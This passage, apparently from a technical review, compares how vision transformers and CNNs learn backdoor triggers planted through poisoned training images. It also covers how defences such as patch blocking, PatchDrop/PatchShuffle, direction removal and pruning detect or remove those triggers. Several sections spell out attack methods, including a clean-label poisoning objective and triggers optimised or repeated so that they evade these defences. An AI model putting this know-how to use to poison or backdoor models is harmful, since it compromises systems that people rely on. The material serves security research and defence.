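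The highest-ranked transformer on the CIFAR-10 list is XCiT-L12, in 44th place with 57.58%. Its rank is weak evidence about the effect of attention, because its developers adapted it from a robust ImageNet model instead of training it on millions of synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Singh and colleagues adapted their ConvNeXt-B from ImageNet in a similar way, and it reached 58.17%, which would place it 38th.

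## Backdoors planted through poisoned training images

A backdoor attack uses poisoned training images to teach a network to assign any image containing the attacker's trigger to a target class. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) found that attacks on ImageNet succeeded more often against ViT-Base than against CNNs. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) found transformers at least as vulnerable as CNNs on smaller datasets. In *You Are Catching My Attention*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that which architecture is more vulnerable depends on the shape of the trigger. The three groups trained their networks very differently, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

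### Visible and hidden triggers on ImageNet

Subramanya and colleagues used a square trigger of 30 by 30 pixels, about 1.8% of the image, in two attacks. The visible one was BadNets, which they applied to images of a single source class.

The hidden attack is a clean-label attack, which means that the poisoned images have correct labels. They don't show the trigger either. The attacker takes an image $t$ of the target class and a source image with the trigger pasted on it, $\tilde s$, and looks for an image $z$ that solves

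$$\min_z \|f(z) - f(\tilde s)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

Here $f$ gives an image's features inside a clean network. The constraint keeps $z$ looking like an ordinary image of the target class, while the objective gives it the features of a triggered source image. The victim's network learns to link those features to the target class, although the trigger doesn't appear in its input until the attacker uses it.

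Each attack used 600 poisoned images. These were only 0.05% of the training set but nearly a third of the images with the target label, because an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images of its own. The researchers then trained only the network's final linear layer, for ten epochs. They measured the attack's success on the source class's validation images and averaged it over ten pairs of classes.

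Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks*, extended the comparison to more networks and to WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. These are the results in per cent:

| Network | Clean accuracy before poisoning | Success, visible square | Success, hidden square | Success, warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
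| VGG16 | 71.6 | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 |
| ResNet18 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 |
| ResNet50 | 73.9 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| ViT-Base | 79.1 | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 |
| CaiT | 82.3 | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 |
| PatchConv | 82.1 | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| ResMLP | 74.8 | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 |

CaiT is a deeper successor to DeiT, and PatchConv is a CNN that uses attention to combine its final features. ResMLP, like MLP-Mixer, mixes its tokens with fixed weights instead of attention. Poisoning lowered every network's clean accuracy by less than two points.

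The hidden attack worked better on ViT-Base than on ResNet50 for nine of the ten pairs of classes and equally well for the tenth. But attacks were only six or seven points less successful on VGG16 than on ViT-Base with both kinds of square, and about as successful on PatchConv as on ResNet50. The networks had also been pre-trained with different recipes, so the table doesn't show a clear difference between transformers and CNNs.

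### What changes without attention

The attacks' low success rates on ResMLP suggest that attention makes a network easier to backdoor. To test this, Subramanya and colleagues replaced the self-attention in ViT-Small with ResMLP's fixed mixing layers and changed nothing else. The attack success rate fell from 69.0% to 54.4% for the visible square, from 56.2% to 37.4% for the hidden one and from 27.4% to 20.4% for warping. Clean accuracy also fell by 5.5 points, but a less accurate network isn't always harder to backdoor. ResNet18 is less accurate than ResNet50 and was easier to attack with both squares.

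The researchers suggest that fixed weights prevent a few tokens from dominating the features, the way they do when an adversarial patch captures attention at test time. Because the network is frozen, the final layer can only use how a clean network already responds to the trigger. These experiments therefore measure how much a small square disturbs existing features, not how readily a transformer learns a new pattern.

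The difference between architectures shrinks when the whole network is trained on poisoned data. The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* reports a test in which networks were trained from scratch for 50 epochs with the visible trigger. The attack succeeded 98.4% of the time on ViT-Small and 89.2% on ResMLP, compared with 69.0% and 27.0% when only the final layer was trained. The test did not include a CNN.

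### Squares and blended pictures

Doan and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had been pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. They used CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs of GTSRB, and Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and poisoned fewer than 10% of the training images. These are the success rates of a BadNets square, in per cent:

| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
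| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GTSRB | 96.5 | 95.6 | 91.2 | 94.3 | 94.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98.0 | 95.8 | 88.6 | 96.2 | 96.9 |

ViT had the highest attack success rate on all three datasets, but DeiT's rate was lower than ResNet18's and BiT's on Tiny ImageNet. WaNet's warping succeeded at least 98% of the time on every network. With rates this close to 100%, the experiment shows that backdoors work on both transformers and convolutional networks but gives little evidence about which learn them more easily.

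Yuan and colleagues found a much larger difference by weakening the trigger. They fine-tuned official DeiT and ResNet checkpoints on ImageNet for one epoch, with 10% of the images poisoned. One trigger was a white square of 16 by 16 pixels. The other was a picture of Hello Kitty, $k$, blended over the whole image:

$$\hat{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,k$$

The blending ratio α was 0.02 or 0.04 in training and 0.2 at test time, so the attacker used a much stronger trigger than the one the network had learned from. The success rates in per cent were:

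| Network | Square filling one token | Square across four tokens | Blended, α = 0.02 | Blended, α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 99.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1 | 94.6 | 94.7 | 99.9 |
| DeiT-T | 96.3 | 91.1 | 21.2 | 91.5 |
| DeiT-S | 96.3 | 94.0 | 21.6 | 94.8 |

DeiT learned the square trigger slightly better than ResNet when the square filled exactly one token, but lost this advantage when the square overlapped four tokens. The blended picture at 2% mostly failed on DeiT but almost always worked on ResNet. Doubling the blending ratio closed most of the gap, so DeiT can learn such a trigger but needs a stronger signal.

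The faint trigger also reduced clean accuracy more in the ResNets than in the DeiTs. At 2%, clean accuracy fell by 10.4 points for ResNet-18 and 7.0 for ResNet-50, which a victim might well notice, but by less than a point for either DeiT.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to self-attention. Their attention maps show that a square filling one token attracts attention, while a faint picture spread over the image doesn't change where the model attends. DeiT's training recipe could also be responsible, because Mixup's blended images may have trained DeiT to give little weight to a 2% overlay. The ResNets were probably trained without Mixup, since their clean accuracies of 69.1% and 76.1% are typical of the traditional recipe, which doesn't use it. Repeating the test on a ResNet trained with Mixup would distinguish between the two explanations.

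Other results show that transformers don't generally resist triggers spread over the whole image. Subramanya and colleagues blended a similar Hello Kitty pattern into ImageNet images and reached a success rate of 86.0% on ViT-Base. Their warping attack worked better on ViT-Base than on any CNN they tested. However, in its main comparison, *MEGATRON* (Gong, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports success rates of 4.6% to 19.7% for WaNet against transformers on all three of Doan and colleagues' datasets, while Doan and colleagues reported 98% or more. This gap probably comes from how each group implemented the attack, and it is far larger than any difference between ViT and ResNet in Doan and colleagues' tests.

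### Poisoning rate, pre-training and fine-tuning

The three studies differ in nearly every setting that affects how well a network learns a trigger:

| | Subramanya and colleagues | Doan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Clean pre-trained networks | Pre-training on ImageNet-21k | Official ImageNet checkpoints |
| Poisoned dataset | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
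| Training on poisoned data | Final layer only, 10 epochs | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, 1 epoch |
| Poisoning rate | 0.05% | Under 10% | 10% in the comparison with ResNet |
| Images the attacker wants misclassified | One source class | Any class | Any class |

A poisoning rate means little without the other details of the experiment. On DeiT-T, Yuan and colleagues' white square succeeded 94.2% of the time at a poisoning rate of 2% but 0.02% of the time at 1%. The attack can't have failed at 1% for lack of poisoned images, because 1% of ImageNet is nearly 13,000 images, more than 20 times the 600 that gave Subramanya and colleagues a success rate of 69.6% on ViT-Base. A more likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues trained for a single epoch with a learning rate of 0.00001, while Subramanya and colleagues trained for ten epochs at a learning rate 100 times higher and had to redirect only one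 class.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports a similar failure. Poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning images didn't plant a BadNets backdoor in ViT-T/16 or ViT-S/16, so the researchers raised the rate to 10%. Yuan and colleagues didn't try the lower rates on a ResNet, so such failures may not mean that transformers need more poisoned data than CNNs.

This evidence suggests that transformers learn a small visible square as a trigger about as readily as CNNs, or somewhat more readily. A very faint blended trigger can be harder to plant in DeiT during brief fine-tuning, though DeiT's earlier training may be the cause. Pre-training confounds all these comparisons, because no study trained a transformer and a CNN from scratch with the same recipe on the same poisoned images.

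None of the three studies tested Swin, but *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) planted backdoors in Swin-T, ViT-B and DeiT-S for image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Swin-T learned the backdoor about as well as ConvNeXt-T, while ViT-B and DeiT-S learned it less reliably but were still clearly vulnerable. The paper attributes this to Swin's windows, which pick up a small trigger in the early layers, whereas global attention can dilute it. In classification, ViT and DeiT learned small squares very well, so the explanation may apply only to segmentation. Swin-T also differs from ViT-B and DeiT-S in more than its windows, so other differences could explain the result.

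### Finding the trigger and covering it

If the trigger alone causes the misclassification, a map of the image regions behind the decision should highlight it. To make such maps for transformers, Subramanya and colleagues used GradRollout, which multiplies each layer's attention weights by the gradient of the predicted class's score and combines the results across layers. For CNNs they used Grad-CAM, which applies a similar gradient weighting to the features of a late convolutional layer.

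Their defence covers the most highlighted part of the image with a black square the size of the trigger and classifies the image again. The table shows how well it worked against the hidden trigger. Overlap is the area that the black square and the trigger share, divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. The other figures are in per cent:

| Network | Overlap | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
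|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 71.6 | 59.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.07 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 66.7 | 55.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.04 | 34.8 | 37.2 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 76.9 |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4 | 14.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 81.6 | 31.0 | 81.7 | 74.2 |

Two squares of equal size with an overlap of 0.47 share about 64% of their area, which was usually enough to disable the backdoor in ViT-Base. The share of triggered images that ViT-Base assigned to their true class rose from 21.4% to 66.0%. For ResNet50, the overlap was little better than the average of about 0.01 expected for two squares placed at random. The black square often covered part of the object instead of the trigger, which explains why clean accuracy fell by more than ten points in all three CNNs.

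Grad-CAM is probably not the cause of the failure, because two other ways of making the maps left the attack's success rate on ResNet18 at 42.2% and 43.2%, slightly above the rate without any defence. But the result applies to hidden triggers in networks with a frozen body, not to all triggers in CNNs. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had used such maps to find BadNets triggers in CNNs, where the trigger is visible in the poisoned training images.

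The defence needs a second pass through the network and a rough idea of the trigger's size. Black squares 10 to 70 pixels wide all lowered the attack's success rate on ViT-Base, and a square exactly the trigger's size worked best. Also covering highlighted regions during training lowered the final rate from 16.4% to 12.6%. Dropping the corresponding tokens during training lowered it to 8.0%, but that figure probably comes from a different number of class pairs, because the accuracy reported with it can't be an average over the original ten.

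Covering one region is much less effective against triggers that span the whole image. On ViT-Base, it lowered the attack success rate from 86.0% to 65.2% for the blended picture and from 41.8% to 36.0% for warping. Covering a random region was enough to lower the warping rate to 39.6%.

### PatchDrop and PatchShuffle

Doan and colleagues' defence covers both kinds of trigger and doesn't need to locate them. It divides the image into a grid, for example of 8 by 8 squares, and disturbs it in two ways. PatchDrop removes the content of randomly chosen squares, and PatchShuffle moves the squares to random positions. The defence then works as follows:

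1. On a set of fewer than 1,000 clean images, it applies each operation $T$ times and counts how often the predicted class changes. For PatchDrop, the count is $F_d(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[F(x) \ne F(R_d^{(t)}(x))\big]$, where $F$ is the model's prediction and $R_d^{(t)}$ the random dropping in trial $t$. The count for PatchShuffle, $F_s(x)$, has the same form.
2. It sets a threshold $k_d$ that 90% of the clean images stay at or below under PatchDrop, and a threshold $k_s$ at the lowest 10% of counts under PatchShuffle.
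3. It flags a new image if $F_d(x) > k_d$ or $F_s(x) < k_s$.

A small trigger stops working when PatchDrop removes it, so the model's prediction changes more often than it would for a clean image. A blended trigger leaves traces in every patch, so it still works after PatchShuffle rearranges the patches. Shuffling destroys the shapes of ordinary objects, so predictions for clean images change more often than predictions for images with a blended trigger.

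The shuffling has to happen before the model adds position information. If π describes the shuffle, $E$ is the linear embedding and $e_j$ is the position embedding for place $j$, the token at place $j$ becomes

$$x_{\pi(j)}E + e_j \;\text{ (shuffled before)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_{\pi(j)}E + e_{\pi(j)} \;\text{ (shuffled after)}$$

Shuffling the image before position embeddings are added gives each piece the embedding of its new place. If the defender instead shuffled the tokens afterwards, each would keep its old embedding, and the model would receive the same tokens in a different order. Attention ignores their order, so the class token's prediction would not change. PatchDrop could also remove tokens at that later stage, but working on the image lets the defender choose any grid and run the same test on a CNN.

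These operations separate clean images from triggered ones less clearly on CNNs than on ViT. With almost half of the image missing, ViT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB fell only slightly, while that of the CNNs fell much further. The square trigger also survived PatchDrop better in CNNs than in ViT. Both differences narrow the gap between the counts for clean and triggered images on CNNs. Under PatchShuffle, blended triggers survived better in ViT than in CNNs, which left a clearer gap in ViT. One likely reason is that a CNN's filters run across the artificial borders between the shuffled squares, whereas a ViT's linear embedding can avoid those borders if the squares match its input patches. PatchShuffle was most reliable on transformers when the squares were about that size.

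The table shows the percentage of triggered images the defence flagged, then the percentage of clean images it flagged by mistake. The blended trigger here is ReFool, which adds a faint reflection to the image.

| Trigger and dataset | ViT | DeiT | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, CIFAR-10 | 90.1 / 0.5 | 91.9 / 3.8 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 90.0 / 12.3 |
| Square, GTSRB | 94.9 / 1.2 | 93.6 / 2.3 | 93.8 / 10.0 | 93.9 / 7.1 |
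| Square, Tiny ImageNet | 95.8 / 35.3 | 95.8 / 35.3 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.6 / 57.4 |
| Reflection, CIFAR-10 | 90.0 / 16.8 | 66.8 / 18.5 | 48.9 / 10.7 | 79.1 / 33.1 |
| Reflection, GTSRB | 84.1 / 4.4 | 83.6 / 6.4 | 80.2 / 3.4 | 83.3 / 7.9 |
| Reflection, Tiny ImageNet | 90.9 / 12.3 | 85.3 / 15.0 | 12.0 / 4.0 | 5.1 / 1.1 |

The defence found square triggers about as often in CNNs as in transformers, and differed mainly in its false alarms. Doan and colleagues write that it wrongly flagged less than 3% of clean images on transformers, but on Tiny ImageNet it flagged more than a third. The largest gap between architectures was for reflection triggers on Tiny ImageNet, where the defence caught most triggered images on ViT and DeiT but very few on ResNet18 and BiT. On GTSRB, it caught reflection triggers about equally well on all four networks.

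A defender who suspects the training data can also train once, remove the images that the defence flags, and train again. On Tiny ImageNet, this lowered the success rate of the square to about 0.5% on all four networks, the same as random guessing among 200 classes. ViT's clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points and DeiT's rose by 1.0, but ResNet18 lost 3.9 points and BiT lost 8.7. With the CNNs, the defence had discarded many clean images along with the poisoned ones.

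### Triggers that evade these defences

Blocking and PatchDrop both rely on the attacker not having planned for them. Yuan and colleagues optimised a trigger to attract a transformer's attention and report that PatchDrop couldn't detect it, because the defence flagged clean images almost as often as triggered ones. In the best setting, their table lists 99.6% of triggered images as detected and a "true negative rate" of 99.6%, which would normally mean almost no false alarms. But in the text they describe this rate as the share of clean images wrongly flagged, and only that reading supports their conclusion.

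PatchDrop may plausibly fail against a trigger so strong that the backdoor works whenever the trigger's own square is not removed. If each trial removes a share $d$ of the squares, the prediction for a triggered image changes in about $dT$ of the $T$ trials, or 10 out of 100 when $d$ is 0.1. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many clean images are close to a decision boundary and may change class more often than that, which would make the threshold too high to catch the triggered image. This argument is untested, but it would also explain why a defence that worked on CIFAR-10 might not work on ImageNet.

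Attackers can also avoid small, conspicuous triggers. Gong and colleagues report that their clean-label attack on ViT, DeiT and CaiT evaded both the blocking defence and Doan and colleagues' method. It worked best on DeiT on all four datasets they tried. *Backdoor Attack Against Vision Transformers via Attention Gradient-Based Image Erosion* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that spreads a faint trigger over many parts of the image, so that discarding the most attended region wouldn't remove it. The attack's reported success rates exceed 95% on ViT-B, DeiT-T and DeiT-S. These results are further evidence that transformers can learn faint triggers designed for their architecture.

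Defences designed for CNNs perform much worse on ViTs, according to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026). The defence in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* did better, lowering the success rate of BadNets on three sizes of ViT to about 1% or less with little loss of clean accuracy. It adds a shortcut branch that quickly learns the poisoned images during fine-tuning, while the original network still handles the clean ones. It relies on the pre-trained network being clean, so it might not help a user who downloads one that already contains a backdoor.

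## Where a trigger works and how the model stores the backdoor

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker if the trigger works anywhere in an image. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, tested whether a trigger learned in one position works in others. They trained networks with the trigger in a fixed position, then moved it across the test images and measured the attack success rate at each position.

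The first CNN had three convolutional and two fully connected layers and was trained on CIFAR-10. Its 3-by-3-pixel trigger moved one pixel at a time, giving 900 positions. The ViT was pre-trained, then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its trigger filled one 16-by-16-pixel input patch and moved from patch to patch, giving 196 positions. The trigger either replaced the pixels beneath it or changed them slightly. A further test used ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

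| Network | Trigger | Position in training | Average success across positions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 3 × 3, replacing or added | Top left or centre | About 10 |
| ResNet-18 | 3 × 3, replacing | Top left | 5.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 9 × 9, replacing | Top left | 7.5 |
| ViT | 16 × 16, added | Centre | 79.8 |
| ViT | 16 × 16, replacing | Centre | 99.3 |

In the small CNN, the trigger stopped working after a shift of a few pixels. An average success rate of 10% is about what a trigger with no effect would get on CIFAR-10 if the count includes images already in the target class. In ResNet-18, the trigger worked only close to its original position.

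The networks were trained differently and their triggers differed in size and position, so the comparison isn't matched. The ViT's trigger also stayed aligned with the token grid. Gu and colleagues' adversarial patches for DeiT-small became almost useless when shifted by one pixel, and a backdoor trigger might be just as sensitive. The experiment shows that a trigger can still work when moved from one input patch to another, but not that it works at every pixel position.

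The strong effect of trigger position in CNNs is surprising because convolution applies the same filters everywhere. In the small CNN, position may matter because the fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. In ResNet-18, a trigger in the corner touches the padding around the image, and the network may have learned the trigger and padding together.

In other CNNs, a trigger could sometimes work away from the position where the model learned it. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moved a BadNets trigger between the centre and the four corners of CIFAR-10 images. A trigger learned in the top left corner could also work in the top right, but not in the bottom corners. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100.

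### What changes when the trigger moves

A ViT's tokens suggest why a trigger can work in a new place. If the attacker adds a trigger $t$ to the input patch $x_j$, the token at position $j$ becomes

$$(x_j + t)E + e_j = x_jE + tE + e_j$$

where $E$ is the linear embedding and $e_j$ the position embedding. The trigger contributes the same vector, $tE$, at every position. Any token can attend to it from the first layer onwards, so the model can respond to $tE$ wherever it occurs, unless training has tied the response to a particular $e_j$.

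A stronger trigger makes $tE$ larger relative to $e_j$, so position should matter less. Consistent with this, Liu, Qiao and colleagues found that average success across positions rose from 67.0% to 98.9% when they increased the Euclidean length of a trigger added at the centre from 0.5 to 4.

Position embeddings could also explain where triggers failed. An added trigger learned in the top left corner worked well only in the same row and column, and triggers learned at the centre were weakest in the four corners. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that a trained ViT has similar position embeddings for patches that are close together or share a row or column. Liu, Qiao and colleagues attribute the movable trigger to self-attention and didn't test position embeddings separately. Repeating the experiment on a ViT without position embeddings would show how much they matter.

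A ViT can also learn a trigger that works in only one position. In the main comparison, a BadNets trigger the size of one input patch succeeded at least 97.8% of the time in its training position on all four datasets. Averaged over all positions, it succeeded 14.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 1.2% on ImageNet. Its change to the ImageNet pictures had a Euclidean length of about 39, nearly twice that of the replacing trigger that averaged 99.3%. If both lengths use the same scale, strength alone can't explain which triggers work in other positions. Yuan and colleagues' trigger, optimised to attract attention, averaged at least 99.8% on every dataset, so the pattern itself probably matters too.

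### Training with several positions

Liu, Qiao and colleagues then trained the ViT with a faint trigger that appeared in one of two positions in each poisoned image. The attack's average success rate was 79.8% with the trigger in the centre alone. Three pairs of positions away from the corners raised it by about 10%, while two opposite corners lowered it to 68.8%.

The full PASTA attack uses nine trigger positions and optimises the trigger and the model together, so the attacker has to control the whole training process. Its success rate across all 196 positions averaged between 97.7% and almost 100% on the four datasets. The average was also at least 99.4% on ViT-Large, DeiT-Tiny, CaiT and BEiT, another ViT variant. The tests didn't include Swin, whose attention windows and relative positions might change the result.

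A movable trigger can also appear several times in one image, which weakens defences that cover or remove parts of the image. With ten copies, the attack almost always succeeded against Subramanya and colleagues' blocking defence, and Doan and colleagues' patch-based test flagged at most 4% of the triggered images. However, this version of the test also flagged at most 3.4% of ordinary BadNets images, far below the rates Doan and colleagues had reported, so the 4% result is weak evidence that movable triggers in particular are hard to detect.

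Blurring was a better defense on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a 5 by 5 pixel Gaussian filter lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to about 1% with one copy of the trigger and to less than 6% with ten or twenty. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 61% to 82% of the time with ten or twenty copies after the same filter was applied.

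### Finding a direction for the trigger

Position tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues looked for the trigger's representation inside the model. They studied backdoored ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench's public collection, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

Their method needs pairs of images that are identical except for the trigger. If $x^l$ is the model's internal activation for the clean image after layer $l$, and $x_t^l$ the activation for the same image with the trigger, the direction is the average difference over $N$ pairs:

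$$r^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \big(x_t^l - x^l\big)$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to individual images and keeps the changes the trigger makes consistently. The researchers computed one version from the class token alone and another from all the tokens.

To test whether the direction causes the backdoor behaviour, they added it to the activations of clean images and subtracted it from those of triggered ones. They used the layer where the effect rose most sharply. These are the averages for the 33 models whose attack success rate was at least 90%:

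| Intervention | Clean images sent to the target class (%) | Triggered images returned to their true class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class token only | 67.6 | 21.3 |
| All tokens | 93.7 | 53.8 |

Without intervention, the models assigned only 2.1% of triggered images to their true class. Adding the all-token direction worked almost as well as the trigger, but subtracting it often failed to restore the correct class.

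The researchers also removed the direction permanently. With $\hat r$ scaled to length 1, they replaced each weight matrix $W$ that writes into the tokens, namely the embedding and the output matrices of every attention and two-layer network, with

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

Because $\hat r^{\top} W_{\text{new}} = 0$, none of these matrices can write anything along $\hat r$. On average, attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

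Those averages conceal a side effect. The detailed results list precision and recall, evidently for the target class. Recall here is the share of clean target-class images that the model still recognises. These are the CIFAR-100 models trained with 5% poisoned images, in per cent:

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Triggered images given their true class after | Target-class recall before | Target-class recall after |
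|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 91 | 70 |
| TrojanNN | 99.7 | 0.0 | 55.7 | 90 | 0 |
| Blended | 99.5 | 53.9 | 22.8 | 92 | 81 |
| SSBA | 98.0 | 0.1 | 73.6 | 89 | 74 |
| WaNet | 75.8 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 75 | 14 |
| BPP | 98.2 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 73 | 38 |

TrojanNN uses a visible pattern in one region, SSBA a faint pattern that differs from image to image, and BPP a reduced colour palette. After the edit, the TrojanNN model misclassified every clean image of the target class. A model that never predicts that class automatically has an attack success rate of zero. This failure barely lowers overall clean accuracy, because the target is one of 100 classes.

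The direction therefore seems to encode both the trigger and ordinary evidence for the target class, at least in some models. The BadNets result is cleaner, since the edited model correctly classified 80.7% of triggered images and 81.8% of clean ones. The edit removed every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100.

None of this is a practical defence, because a defender rarely knows the trigger.

### Patch-shaped and hidden triggers

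The direction appears in different layers for different triggers. With fixed visible triggers such as BadNets and TrojanNN, adding the all-token direction worked from the earliest layers, but adding the class-token direction worked only in later ones. The model evidently detects the trigger early, in the tokens it covers, and passes the information to the class token later. Blended behaved similarly, although the picture it adds covers the whole image. Each token contains a different part of that picture, so the model has to detect a different feature in each one.

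The hidden triggers WaNet, SSBA and BPP reached the class token earlier. SSBA reached it around the fifth or sixth of twelve layers on all three datasets, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect these small disturbances in each token separately, whereas visible triggers require detectors tied to particular positions. This account fits the BadNets trigger that worked in only one place in the PASTA tests, but it doesn't fit the triggers that worked across most of the image.

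DeiT-S and Swin-S gave similar results on Tiny ImageNet. Swin has no class token, so the researchers used the average of its tokens instead. The resulting direction worked only in the last few layers with BadNets, but from the middle of the network onward with WaNet. Swin's windowed attention didn't change the broad difference between the two triggers.

Hidden triggers also had more in common with adversarial examples. PGD at 8/255 was run on 3,200 clean images, using CIFAR-100 models trained with 10% poisoned data. With the BPP model, 41% of the altered images ended up in the target class, compared with 4% for WaNet and 0.2% for Blended. If the images were spread evenly over the wrong classes, about 1% would end up in the target class.

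For BPP, the change PGD made inside a middle layer closely matched the backdoor direction when the image ended up in the target class. The average cosine similarity was 0.80 for these images and 0.23 for the others. For BadNets, the similarity was close to zero for both groups. This is probably because small changes to every pixel can imitate BPP's faint trigger but can't reproduce the BadNets square.

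### Detection from the weights

If a hidden trigger affects the class token early, the early layers may contain unusually direct connections to the target class. Karayalçin and colleagues looked for these connections by comparing each class's row $c_i$ in the final classifier with the output matrices $W$ of the first few layers. The score for class $i$ was the number of entries in $|c_i^{\top}W|$ above a threshold. They flagged a model if the gap between its two highest scores was more than three times the spread of all the scores except the highest.

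The test takes about a minute per model and needs no images. It identified the target class for WaNet and BPP under many combinations of threshold and number of layers, gave borderline results for SSBA, and failed on TrojanNN and other patch-shaped triggers. It could complement defences that look for a conspicuous square. But the main results cover only backdoored models, so they don't show how often the test would flag a clean one. The researchers also expect an attacker who controls training could evade it fairly easily.

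### Do CNN defences weaken on transformers?

Karayalçin and colleagues claim that CNN defences do much worse on ViTs. They base this on BackdoorBench's online leaderboard for CIFAR-100 and ran no such comparison themselves. The benchmark covers 12 attacks and 16 defences on four networks, including ViT-B/16 and PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. In the BackdoorBench paper, Wu, Chen and colleagues analyse defences only on PreAct-ResNet18 and leave the ViT results to a supplement and the leaderboard. Their comparison of how well attacks work on different architectures also omits ViT, so the published analysis doesn't explain the gap.

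The benchmark's summary score complicates a comparison between architectures. With $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ for the fall in attack success and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ for the fall in clean accuracy, the defence effectiveness rate is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. A perfect defence scores 1 if the attack always worked beforehand, but only 0.7 if it worked 40% of the time. Some of the benchmark's ViTs trained on 1% poisoned data had attack success rates of only about 40% to 70%, and one attack never reached 5% on the available ViTs. Lower scores on ViT could therefore partly reflect weaker attacks.

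The networks also differ in more than architecture. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the benchmark's ViT-B/16 reached 84.6% accuracy and its PreAct-ResNet18 reached 71.0%, a gap that suggests the ViT was pre-trained.

Nor do these defences work uniformly well on CNNs. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024) used BackdoorBench's attack settings on PreAct-ResNet18 and CIFAR-10. These are the success rates of the hidden SSBA trigger after several defences:

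| Defence | Method | Success left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.9 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes units that are inactive on clean images | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on clean images | 74.8 |
| CLP | Removes channels with suspicious weights | 68.1 |
| ANP | Removes units that are sensitive to small disturbances | 60.2 |
| i-BAU | Trains the model to resist adversarial examples | 4.0 |
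| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs the trigger and retrains | 0.6 |

ANP left only 1.3% and i-BAU 27.1% against Input-Aware, whose trigger also varies between images. Using another attack could easily change the result of a comparison between a ViT and a CNN.

### What the defences assume

Some of these defences rely on parts that a standard ViT doesn't have. Fine-pruning removes units from the last convolutional layer, and CLP examines convolutional channels. Wu, Chen and colleagues note that the pruning methods ANP, EP and BNP need batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from many images. ViTs instead use layer normalisation, which works on one token at a time. Some CNNs, such as ConvNeXt, also use layer normalisation, so these three methods would have to be adapted for them too.

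Liu, Qiao and colleagues adapted fine-pruning and ANP to ViTs by removing neurons from the two-layer network inside each block. On a ViT-Tiny with the PASTA backdoor, removing 10% of the neurons with ANP reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 27.6%, while attack success fell by only 10.6%. Removing 20% eliminated the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy to chance. Fine-pruning also destroyed clean accuracy before or along with the backdoor. They used an attack designed for ViTs and tested no CNN, so their results don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the attack.

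The direction experiments suggest why pruning is poorly suited to removing the backdoor. If a backdoor direction is spread evenly over the 768 entries of a token, deleting one entry removes only 1/768 of the direction's squared length, while the weight edit removes all of it. This argument applies less directly to the neurons that Liu, Qiao and colleagues pruned, because those neurons are inside the two-layer networks and are not entries of the token.

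For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images to that class. It flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change, with an anomaly score above 2. The method does not assume a convolutional network. On a ViT-Tiny, it detected the small, fixed trigger of a BadNets backdoor with a score of 7.05, but it missed the other kinds of trigger used by WaNet and PASTA, which scored below 2.

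### Fine-tuning settings

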